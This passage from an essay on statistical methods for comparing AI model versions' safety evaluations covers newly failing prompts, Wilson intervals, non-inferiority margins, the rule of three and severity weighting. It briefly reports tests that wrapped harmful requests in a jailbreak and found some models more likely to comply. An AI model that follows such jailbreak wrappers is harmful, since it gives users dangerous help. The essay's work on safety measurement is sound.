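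Publishing newly failing and newly passing prompts separately solves this problem. Only the newly failing share needs justification, and a developer can set a limit on it without penalising improvements. Researchers still set such limits. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits the share of newly wrong answers while teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer.

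Each share is a simple proportion of the prompts, so it can have its own interval. The usual approximation works poorly for small proportions, and the Wilson interval is a better choice. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, a benchmark of bias in compressed models, uses it for every rate. If p is the share and n the number of prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

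| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed share | 2.0% (1.5 to 2.7) | 5.0% (4.1 to 6.0) | 5.0% (4.1 to 6.0) |
| Newly failing | 1.5% (1.1 to 2.1) | 3.0% (2.3 to 3.8) | 2.5% (1.9 to 3.3) |
| Newly passing | 0.5% (0.3 to 0.9) | 2.0% (1.5 to 2.7) | 2.5% (1.9 to 3.3) |
| Share of the new version's failures that are new | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| New failures compared with unrelated versions | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

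The formula also works when there are no new failures. For zero out of 2,000 prompts, the interval runs up to about 0.2%, so finding none doesn't prove that new failures are impossible. If the list contains groups of related prompts, the interval needs the same adjustment as the one for the violation rate. Checking whether the newly failing and newly passing intervals overlap is not a sound way to decide if the model got worse, because the two shares come from the same prompts. McNemar's test already compares them.

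*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that up to three in ten of an updated model's errors on two language tasks were new. By comparison, half of the failures in Table 1 are new, as are all of the failures in the other two tables.

The bottom row is a ratio from Yan and colleagues, who divide the newly failing share by the share expected if the two models' errors were independent. In Table 1 the expected share is 98% × 3% = 2.94% and the actual share is 1.5%, so the ratio is about 0.5. A ratio near 1, as in Tables 2 and 3, means that the old version's result on a prompt doesn't usefully predict the new version's. Yan and colleagues found a ratio of 0.30 for two separately trained copies of the same image classifier.

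Developers can reduce new failures, which is another reason to measure them. Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had got right. The share of newly wrong images fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate barely changed, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Bansal and colleagues found that stronger pressure to avoid new errors eventually reduced accuracy, so driving the newly failing share to zero may not be worth the lost accuracy.

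For severity scores, Echterhoff and colleagues propose measuring the share of cases that got worse, the share that got better, and the average size of the change in each direction. In the three-prompt example of Hand's paradox, the new version is worse on two prompts by an average of 1 grade and better on one prompt by 5 grades. A reader can explain the paradox from these four numbers, but not from CL or the count of worse prompts alone.

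A changed outcome does not always mean a change in caution. An AI agent may avoid doing harm only because it lacks the skill to complete the task. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each of its 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that requires similar skills, and scores safety only on tasks whose twin the agent can complete. The same precaution would help with version comparisons. If the old version failed the twin and the new one passes it, a new safety failure on the risky task may mean that the model has become more capable, with no loss of caution. The failure still endangers users, but it may need a different remedy.

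### Prompts outside the test

The changed share covers only the prompts in the evaluation. A model can keep the same outcome on almost all of them and still behave badly elsewhere, as Ferrara's results for several compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B illustrate. At every degree of compression, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of multiple-choice questions. At most about 4% of the refusal outcomes and 6% of the multiple-choice outcomes could therefore have changed between any two versions.

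The same compressed models produced unsolicited stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions in eight languages. In one example from Ferrara (2026), *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, a user planning business workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. The user doesn't ask for a generalisation about either nationality, but the model's answer could include one.

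Ferrara's study is much stronger evidence of a gap in standard tests than of damage from compression. An independent judge model flagged stereotypes in 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6% of answers as compression increased from about five bits per weight to about one. All three figures are for compressed versions, and the last two are practically equal. With a smaller judge from the same family as the tested model, the rate rose steadily, but only from 4.2% to 7.8%. Ferrara therefore calls the effect of compression provisional, although both articles also describe compressed models as "measurably more biased".

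Ferrara also lists eight stereotypes that the most compressed version asserted and a less compressed one declined to assert. The prompts that elicited them are newly failing, and an evaluator who tested only refusals and multiple-choice answers would have missed them all. Ferrara recommends that safety tests include open-ended questions in more than one language, and that evaluators run the tests on the version users will receive.

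## The case for deciding by an agreed margin and by severity

The release decision depends on whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than the developer can accept. The p-value, the interval, both effect sizes and the list of changed prompts describe how the versions differ, but nobody can calculate from them how much worsening is acceptable. Supporters of a non-inferiority margin want the decision-maker to set that limit before the evaluation and release the model only if the evidence rules out anything larger. They also need a way to treat severe failures separately, because a single violation rate counts a rude reply and instructions for a nerve agent equally.

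### "Not significant" does not mean "no worse"

An ordinary significance test assumes that the versions are equally safe, so a non-significant result may mean that they are alike or that the test used too few prompts to detect a difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns against treating such a result as evidence of equivalence.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

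In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, models failed a basic safety standard in 6 of 72 cases with the study's added guidance and in 1 of 72 without it. The p-value was 0.116, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a very large increase in failures. The study rightly draws no conclusion about safety from this result.

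OpenAI's remark that most of GPT-5.5's regressions were not significant has the same weakness. With a 67-prompt extremism list, for example, the data would still be consistent with a true rise of more than ten points. A release rule based on significance also gives developers a reason to run small tests, because with fewer prompts they are less likely to find a regression that delays the release.

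### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the developer needs enough data to rule that out.

1. Before running the evaluation, choose a margin M for the rise in the violation rate.
2. Take as the hypothesis to reject that the new version's violation rate is higher than the old one's by M or more.
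3. Calculate the difference between the rates and its 95% interval from the paired results.
4. Pass the new version if the upper end of the interval is below M.

With the usual approximation, the last step is the same as checking whether (M − difference)/standard error exceeds 1.96. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which sets out these rules for comparing AI methods, calls this a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

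An equivalence test rules out a large difference in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and the versions pass if the whole 90% interval lies between −M and M. The test suits a compressed model better than an update, because an update much safer than its predecessor would fail.

Medical researchers use both tests. According to *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to the subject, equivalence trials can show that a generic drug matches the original or that different batches of a vaccine produce the same immune response. Non-inferiority trials are useful when a new treatment has some other advantage. For example, a simpler operation may be worth adopting if it works about as well as the standard one. Model updates are usually similar, since the developer wants the new version for its other abilities and has to show that safety has not declined too much.

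A tighter margin requires more prompts. If the versions are equally safe and 2% of prompts change outcome between them, an evaluator needs about 390 prompts for an 80% chance of passing the test with a 2-point margin, and about four times as many with a 1-point margin.

### Two rises of one point

The next table applies a 2-point margin to the three example tables and to the 200-prompt comparison in which three prompts newly failed and one newly passed.

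| | Rise (points) | 95% interval (points) | Exact two-sided p-value | Passes a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 200 prompts | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.63 | No |
| Table 2 | 1.0 | 0.02 to 1.98 | 0.057 | Barely |
| Table 3 | 0.0 | −0.98 to 0.98 | 1 | Yes |

In Table 1, the new version is significantly worse, but it passes because the data rule out a rise of 2 points. In the 200-prompt comparison, the rise is the same and the difference is not significant, but the new version fails because the true rise could be as large as 3 points. A team that relied on the p-value would therefore delay the model that passes and release the one that fails.

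In clinical trials, a treatment can be clearly worse and still count as non-inferior. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes this as unlikely except in very large studies. It will be much more common in AI evaluations, because adding a thousand prompts costs far less than recruiting a thousand patients. A developer should therefore report a result like the one in Table 1 as "worse, but within the margin", since "non-inferior" alone would mislead most readers.

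The result in Table 2 is so close to the limit that whether the new version passes depends on how the interval is calculated. The Tango interval, an alternative for paired results that is more reliable when few prompts change, has an upper end of 2.01 points, so the new version would narrowly fail. For the 200-prompt comparison, the Tango interval extends to about 3.9 points. The evaluator should choose the interval method along with the margin.

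Table 3 passes easily because this test, too, uses only the net difference. A developer who wants to limit new failures needs a separate margin for the newly failing share. With a margin of 2%, Table 3 would fail because the interval for that share extends to 3.3%.

A 2-point margin is also far too generous for a model that violates on 2% of prompts, because it would allow the rate to double. In Table 1, violations rose by half, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 93%. If the developer had agreed to accept an increase of at most a quarter, or 0.5 points, the new version would have failed.

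Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, applied a non-inferiority test to real safety results. They studied models that divide their work among many small networks called experts. These models run faster if the operator uses fewer experts for each token, but doing so made some of them more likely to answer harmful requests. Their remedy uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response, then fewer for the rest.

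A test of the remedy used 889 new requests, wrapped in a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, and a margin of 3 points. Compared with the original models, the violation rate rose by 0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.8 for OLMoE and 2.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The first two models passed, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed because the data did not rule out a rise above the margin, even though the measured rise was within it.

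### When no severe failures appear

For the most dangerous kinds of response, both versions may show no failures in testing. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

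For 2,000 prompts, the limit is 0.15%. (The Wilson interval gives about 0.2% because it is two-sided.) At a rate of 0.15%, a model would produce 1,500 severe failures per million similar requests, so two versions with no severe failures on the same 2,000 prompts could still differ enough to matter.

Drug researchers use this rule to plan studies. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have shown only that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

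Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. Reducing that chance below 5% requires about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the failure rate is 0.01%. For a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, so existing benchmarks can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

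The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and thinks before testing that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Kaur calculates that the regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure if "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%. If the rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, the number rises to about 92,000.

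Evaluators can also use a stronger attack instead of more prompts. Kaur gives the example of an expert attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such attack fails, the result is as informative as a clean result on roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. To establish the attack's success rate, the evaluator has to try it on a model known to be unsafe.

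A control of this kind would improve non-inferiority tests too. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes that a study may find no difference because it could not have detected one. If a list of requests is so easy that even an unsafe model refuses them all, every update will pass. Running a deliberately weakened model on the list would reveal the problem.

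Readers can't apply the rule of three unless they know the number of prompts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't explain how it rounds. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### Weighing one severe failure against many mild ones

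Vaccine trials commonly count side effects by grade. *Safety and immunogenicity of the LC16m8 vaccine against mpox* reports that 283 of 389 vaccinated people had a grade 1 reaction, 56 had grade 2 and 23 had grade 3. Nobody had a grade 4 or grade 5 (fatal) reaction, and the paper gives the upper limit for each as 0.8%, which matches 3/389. These counts show that nearly everyone had some reaction but very few had a serious one, whereas the overall reaction rate of 93% alone would have suggested a dangerous vaccine.

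A safety team can do the same with violations, and can also weight each grade by how much harm it does. The figures below are for an invented update tested on 2,000 prompts.

| Severity | Weight | Newly passing | Newly failing | Change in weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, such as an insulting joke | 1 | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Serious, such as usable advice on fraud | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Severe, such as usable help with a biological weapon | 100 | 0 | 1 | +100 |
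| Total | | 42 | 13 | +70 |

The violation rate falls by about 1.5 points with an exact p-value of about 0.0001, so the update is a clear improvement by the usual test. It would also pass any non-inferiority margin on the overall rate. But with these weights, the update does more harm than good, because the one severe failure outweighs the net reduction of 30 mild ones.

People will disagree about whether a severe failure should count 100 times as much as a mild one, but they may not have to settle the exact number. The update is harmful on balance at any weight above 30, and few people would choose a weight of 30 or less when the severe failure is help with a biological weapon.

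The weighted total is very imprecise, though, because it depends heavily on one response. One observed failure is compatible with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 per 2,000 prompts. If the other rows stay the same, the total could be anywhere from −27 to +527. The team should therefore treat the total as a warning rather than a measurement, read the severe response and try to reproduce it. As Kaur points out, reproducing a failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, but a clean result doesn't prove that it can't.

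A simpler rule would block the release after any confirmed severe failure. On its own, this rule would encourage developers to test as little as possible, because fewer prompts are less likely to reveal a failure. It therefore needs a minimum number of prompts, which the developer can calculate with the rule of three. For example, to claim that severe failures occur on fewer than 0.1% of prompts, the developer would need to test about 3,000 prompts and find no severe failures.

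### Official rules on comparing versions

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains something close to a non-inferiority test, but without a number. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if it meets three conditions for the risk in question:

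- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to believe that it has increased.

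These benchmarks measure capabilities, including dangerous ones, so a lower score is safer. They don't measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. A rise in the violation rate like the one in Table 1 would come under the third condition, where the developer has to judge whether the increase in risk is "material".

The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information. Unlike a wider non-inferiority margin, which makes a test easier to pass, a wider safety margin makes it harder. The code doesn't specify a size for the safety margin, a maximum for the "negligible" error, or a statistical test.

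A model that qualifies for this classification doesn't need evaluation by independent outside experts for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for these models. The developer must justify the classification to the EU's AI Office, and an exact margin would make that justification much easier to check.

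US and UK guidance is less specific about comparisons. NIST's draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but its practices are voluntary. In a separate publication from February 2026, NIST proposes statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely, and tests them on 22 language models. The UK and the US belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which asks evaluators to report uncertainty and to use a power analysis to choose the number of test items. For risk assessment, the Network suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages. Its guidance doesn't cover refusal testing or the interpretation of results, and it sets no margin.

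### Who sets the margin

The most obvious objection to a margin is that somebody has to choose it. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a paper on drug approval, acknowledges that patients and doctors may disagree about what loss is acceptable, and that some may object to losses smaller than the trial's margin. Grissom and Kim (2012), in *Effect sizes for research*, describe a clinical standard by which the patient decides how much benefit would justify a treatment's costs and risks. An AI developer gains from releasing a model while users and the public bear much of the risk, so there is a good case for involving outsiders in choosing the margin.

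Supporters can reply that developers already judge whether a change is small enough, as when OpenAI calls a model "on par" with its predecessor or Google DeepMind writes that safety "regressed slightly". A published margin would let others see and challenge that judgement.

*Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes drug regulators' method for deriving a margin. Researchers estimate how much better the existing drug is than a placebo and take the lower end of the 95% interval. They then set the margin so that the new drug keeps a meaningful part of that benefit, typically at least half.

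The method doesn't transfer well to model updates. Suppose a model without safety training violates on 60% of prompts and the old version on 2%. Safety training cut the rate by 58 percentage points, so preserving half of the benefit would allow a rise of 29 points. Even preserving 95% would allow a rise of 2.9 points, which would more than double the old version's rate. A margin based on how many more violations users would encounter makes more sense, but it depends on good estimates of ordinary traffic.

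*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or the known noise in the measurements. Noise is a poor basis for a safety margin, because a developer with a noisier test would be allowed a larger increase in harm. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, proposes checkpoints that block a model update unless it meets set standards, but lists choosing reliable thresholds as an unsolved problem.

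Choosing the margin after seeing the results would defeat its purpose, because a developer that saw the interval for Table 1 could turn a failure into a pass by picking 2 points instead of 1.5. Researchers don't always set the margin in advance. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they set their equivalence margin after the first two models had run. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points once the results were known. All five comparisons fell within it, but the study labels the analysis exploratory because the margin was chosen after the results.

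*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that its data support instead of choosing one. For a non-inferiority test, this is the upper end of the interval, which is 1.6 points for Table 1, about 2.0 for Table 2 and 3.0 for the 200-prompt comparison. Readers can then apply their own margins. This is a good way to publish results, but the developer still needs its own margin to decide what to release.

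### Small losses that add up

Several updates can each pass the margin and still add up to an unacceptable decline in safety. If five successive updates each raised the violation rate by one percentage point, as in Table 1, the rate would go from 2% to 7%, and every update could pass a 2-point margin against the version before it.

The developer can solve this problem by comparing each new version with a fixed reference as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the original version is the reference, the second one-point rise would bring the total to 2 points and the update would fail. This requires keeping the reference model and the old prompts available.

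*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a study of a small model that trains on problems it sets itself, uses a margin to decide whether to release a new version. The developers keep a separate test for each earlier release, and a new version can't lose more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on any of these tests. Any check they haven't run counts as failed. The rule prevents losses from accumulating only if they measure each drop from a fixed score, such as the one the earlier release achieved on its own test.

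The EU code partly addresses the problem by requiring a reference model to have been through a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code appeared. But nothing in the relevant appendix clearly prevents a "similarly safe" model from becoming the reference for the next one, so small increases in risk could still accumulate.

### Whether people can grade severity consistently

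Severity grades are useful only if different graders assign roughly the same ones. In *SafeStart*, two people labelled 587 responses without knowing which configuration produced them and agreed on 97.3%. That is encouraging, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers treated partial answers to harmful requests.

For Qwen1.5-MoE with fewer experts and no remedy, the human labels showed a rise of 13.6 points when only clearly harmful responses counted and 17.0 points when partial answers counted too. The rise was 18.4 points with the automated grader, which treated most partial answers as harmful. All three figures are far above a 3-point margin, so counting partial answers would not have changed the decision. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the human labels showed a rise of 2.5 points without partial answers (p = 0.088), which is below the margin, and 4.7 points with them (p = 0.007), which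 is above it.

When failures are rare, agreement between raters can look better than it is, and so can a grader's accuracy. In *PresenceBench*, raters agreed on 99.72% of safety ratings, but only 13 of the 360 cases were failures. An evaluator should check agreement on the violations separately, particularly at the boundary between serious and severe, where one changed label could block a release.

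## Whether the two effect sizes add anything to pass-or-fail results

Most published safety comparisons report only a violation rate for each model version, without severity grades. On data like these, the overlap coefficient (OVL) and the common-language effect size (CL) are just the difference between the two rates in another form.

### Two formulas for one difference

Score a violation as 1 and a pass as 0, and let p be the old version's violation rate and q the new one's. To get OVL, take the smaller of the two versions' shares at each score and add them up. The smaller share of violations is min(p, q) and the smaller share of passes is 1 − max(p, q), so

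OVL = min(p, q) + 1 − max(p, q) = 1 − |p − q|.

Pastore and Calcagnì give a second formula for the overlap, one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions. The versions differ by |p − q| in their share of violations and by the same amount in their share of passes. Half the sum is therefore |p − q|, so this formula also gives an overlap of 1 − |p − q|.

For CL, draw one random response from each version. The new response violates and the old one passes with probability q(1 − p). The two tie with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and ties count as half:

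CL = q(1 − p) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (q − p)/2.

Tables 1 and 2 both have rates of 2% and 3%, so both have an OVL of 0.99 and a CL of 0.505. Table 3 has an OVL of 1 and a CL of 0.5, the values for two identical versions.

Reporting OVL alongside CL doesn't help with pass-or-fail data, because OVL can be calculated from CL as 1 − |2CL − 1|. The violation rate determines the spread of a pass-or-fail score, so OVL can't add the information about spread that its advocates wanted from it.

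The two rates are more informative than either effect size. In OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5, the violation rate rose from zero to 7.5% for extremism and from 5.7% to 13.2% for hate. Both rises give an OVL of 0.925 and a CL of 0.5375, so a reader with only those figures couldn't tell a new problem from an old one that had roughly doubled.

CL also loses the simple interpretation that made it attractive. In Tables 1 and 2, if we pair a random response from each version, the new version's response is worse in 2.9% of pairs, better in 1.9% and tied in 95.1%. CL is 50.5% because it includes half of the ties, so it is false to say that "a random response from the new version is worse 50.5% of the time."

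Conventional labels for effect sizes are no better suited to rare violations. On pass-or-fail data, Cliff's delta is q − p, and Ortin's threshold for a "small" effect is about 0.147. If a model's violation rate rose from 2% to 16%, the delta would be 0.14, which is below that threshold even though the model would violate eight times as often.

The difference in violation rates already gives readers what advocates of the two effect sizes rightly want, a measure of the effect itself rather than a p-value that depends on the sample size. The difference doesn't tend to grow just because more data are collected, and "one more violation per hundred prompts" is easier to understand than a common-language effect size of 0.505.

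### The smallest changed share the rates allow

The share of prompts on which the versions differ depends on how many failures they have in common, which can't be calculated from the two failure rates. An OVL of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that the versions differ on 1% of the prompts. They differ on 2% in Table 1 and 5% in Table 2.

Let t be the share of prompts on which both versions violate. Then p − t of the prompts are newly passing, q − t are newly failing, and the changed share is p + q − 2t. The shared failures can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. They also can't be fewer than p + q − 1, which matters only if the rates add up to more than 100%. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, apply these limits, known as Fréchet bounds, to drug trials, where researchers know the recovery rate with and without a drug but never see both outcomes for the same patient.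 Putting the largest and smallest possible t into the formula gives

|p − q| ≤ changed share ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

The share of prompts whose results differ between the two versions is at least 1 − OVL, which is the difference between their failure rates. The share equals this minimum when the versions fail on as many of the same prompts as possible.

| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
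| OVL | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| CL | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Smallest possible changed share (1 − OVL) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Actual changed share | 2.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Largest possible changed share | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The range is much wider when both versions fail often. For harassment in the GPT-5.5 table, the changed share could be as high as 38.8%, even though the OVL of 0.968 could be read as near-identical behaviour.

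Zhang and Richardson also ask what can be predicted about a single prompt from the two rates. If the rates add up to no more than 5%, as they do in all three example tables, predicting that a random prompt's outcome is unchanged will be right at least 95% of the time. Violations can still have risen by a statistically significant amount, because the rise may come from a small minority of prompts. But if both rates lie between 5% and 95%, as they do for harassment, no useful prediction is possible at that level of confidence. The prompt could be newly failing, newly passing or unchanged.

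*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives limits on the fraction of users whom a change makes worse off in an online experiment, which corresponds to the newly failing share here. For model versions, the newly failing share is at least q − p (or zero, if the failure rate fell) and at most the smaller of q and 1 − p. The range is 1.0% to 3.0% for Tables 1 and 2, and zero to 2.5% for Table 3. The shares in Tables 2 and 3 are at the top of their ranges.

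In one of Kallus's examples, half of users click on a page with the old design and half click with the new one. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have made every user who used to click stop and everyone else start. Kallus argues that a change with zero average effect therefore "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'" Similarly, if two model versions each violated on half of the prompts, OVL would be 1 and CL 0.5 whether they violated on the same prompts or on opposite halves.

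Results by category narrow the range, because the limits apply within each category and the evaluator can add them up. In the earlier example, self-harm violations in Table 3 rose from 2 to 12 while all other violations fell from 48 to 38. At least 10 prompts are therefore newly failing and at least 10 newly passing, which raises the smallest possible changed share from zero to 1.0%. The true share is still five times as large. Kallus proves that rates give the exact newly failing share only if, in every category, at least one version always passes or always fails. GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, always passed on extremism.

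These limits are useful mainly to outsiders who have only published rates, since an evaluator with paired results can simply count the changed prompts.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, Kallus also shows that the average effect and the fraction harmed are enough to calculate the average effect on the worst-affected part of the population. The share of cases that newly fail is therefore the figure to print beside the difference in violation rates.

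### Graded scores can hide the same changes

Severity grades make OVL and CL more informative, but neither figure uses the pairing. Suppose three prompts have these scores, where higher is worse:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New version | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The new version is worse on two of the three prompts. But each version has one score of 1, one of 2 and one of 3, so OVL is 1. Of the nine possible pairs of an old and a new score, the new score is higher in three, lower in three and equal in three, so CL is 0.5. The two averages are also equal. Any statistic that compares the two lists of scores without matching them by prompt will show no difference.

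For graded scores, 1 − OVL is still the smallest possible share of prompts whose score changed. In the earlier table of severity grades from 0 to 3, OVL was 0.95, so if both versions answered the same prompts, at least 5% of them must have changed grade. Every prompt could have changed grade, because no grade is common enough to guarantee that both versions gave it on the same prompt.

In Hand's paradox, CL points in the opposite direction from the prompt-by-prompt comparison. Greenland and colleagues use three sets of outcomes to show how much the matching matters. The same effect appears with three prompts on which the old version scores 2, 4 and 6 and the new version scores 1, 3 and 5 in some order.

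| New scores on the prompts where the old version scored 2, 4 and 6 | Prompts that got worse | CL |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 3, 1, 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |

In the first row the update improved every prompt, and in the last it made most of them worse.

*Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, notes that the two comparisons are guaranteed to agree only under a strong assumption, such as that the treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount. It therefore favors the comparison within each patient. The same weakness affects several popular trial statistics built on CL, including the "win ratio", which is the number of pairs in which the treated patient does better divided by the number in which the untreated patient does better.

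### The paired form of CL

Ruscio and Gera describe a version of CL for matched scores, which Vargha and Delaney introduced. It compares each prompt only with itself:

paired CL = [number of prompts with new > old + ½ × number of tied prompts] / n.

The paired CL for the three prompts with scores of 1, 2 and 3 is 0.67, correctly showing that two of the three got worse. It also resolves Hand's paradox, because the three rows of the last table have paired CLs of 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

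On pass-or-fail results, though, the paired form is no improvement. The prompts with a higher new score are the b newly failing ones, and the a + d unchanged prompts are ties, so

paired CL = [b + ½(a + d)] / n = ½ + (b − c)/(2n) = ½ + (q − p)/2.

Counting ties as half makes the paired CL equal to the unpaired CL, which removes the information that pairing was meant to add. The calculation is (30 + 980)/2,000 in Table 1 and (60 + 950)/2,000 in Table 2, and both equal 0.505.

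Ties also make the paired form easy to misread on graded data. Ruscio and Gera reanalysed a study of 83 people's promises to their partners and found a paired CL of 0.66, which they describe as a 66% chance that a random person kept fewer promises than they had made. But presumably nobody kept more promises than they had made, so everyone else was tied. Ties count as half, so if w is the share who kept fewer, then w + ½(1 − w) = 0.66, which means w is 32% and about two thirds of the people kept all their promises.

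Greenland and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. If ties count as half, a treatment that affects nobody scores 0.5, and one that helps half the patients and doesn't affect the rest scores 0.25, although neither harms anyone. Safety results contain many ties because most prompts receive the lowest grade from both versions. An evaluator who uses the paired form should therefore publish the shares of prompts that got worse, stayed the same and got better.

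### Rare and severe responses

A change in the most dangerous responses barely affects OVL or CL. In the earlier bell-curve example, where OVL was 0.92, the shift of 0.2 standard deviations has a larger proportional effect further out in the tail:

| Cutoff, in standard deviations above the old average | Old version's scores above it | New version's scores above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 1.3 |
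| 2 | 2.28% | 3.59% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.256% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0072% | 2.3 |

If a score above three standard deviations means usable help with a weapon, the number of such responses nearly doubles, from about 1,350 to 2,560 per million similar requests. Real severity scores won't follow a bell curve that far from the average, so the exact ratios are only illustrative.

A change confined to the tail is even harder to detect. If an update alters only one response in a thousand, OVL can't fall below 0.999 and CL can't move by more than 0.001, even if every altered response changes from a refusal to a complete set of instructions.

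With severity grades, CL also gives the least weight to the steps that matter most. It scores each new response by the share of old responses it exceeds, counting ties as half. Moving up one grade therefore counts for much more where old responses are common than where they are rare. Suppose that of the old version's 2,000 responses, 1,940 are harmless, 40 are mild violations, 14 are serious and 6 are severe. The table shows two possible updates.

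| | Harmless / mild / serious / severe | OVL | CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmless responses become mild violations | 1,930 / 50 / 14 / 6 | 0.995 | 0.5025 |
| Ten serious violations become severe | 1,940 / 40 / 4 / 16 | 0.995 | 0.50003 |

The second update nearly triples the number of severe violations, but it changes CL only about a hundredth as much as the first does. Any plausible weighting by harm would reverse their ranking.

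Advocates of these measures consider their resistance to extreme values an advantage. Ruscio and Gera call CL "highly robust to the influence of outliers", and Pastore and Calcagnì say OVL reduces the bias that outliers cause. That is reasonable in psychology, where one odd score may come from a participant who misread the question. In a safety test, an extreme score might be a grader's mistake, but it might also be the failure the test was designed to find, so someone should read the response before relying on a statistic that gives its score little weight.

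### When the measures do add information

Defenders of OVL and CL can accept the algebra and argue that the problem is the pass-or-fail labels. A pass-or-fail verdict on a single response discards most of what the evaluator could have learned, and no summary statistic can recover it. They can argue that the effect sizes are informative when evaluators use graded scores, several runs of each prompt and the paired form of CL.

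Suppose, for example, that an evaluator runs each of 2,000 prompts ten times. The old version violates every time on 40 prompts and never on the rest. One update makes the model violate every time on 20 more prompts, and another makes it violate once in ten runs on 200 more. Either update raises the overall violation rate from 2% to 3%. The effect sizes below use each prompt's violation rate as its score.

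| | 20 prompts go from 0/10 to 10/10 | 200 prompts go from 0/10 to 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in violation rate (points) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OVL | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CL | 0.505 | 0.549 |
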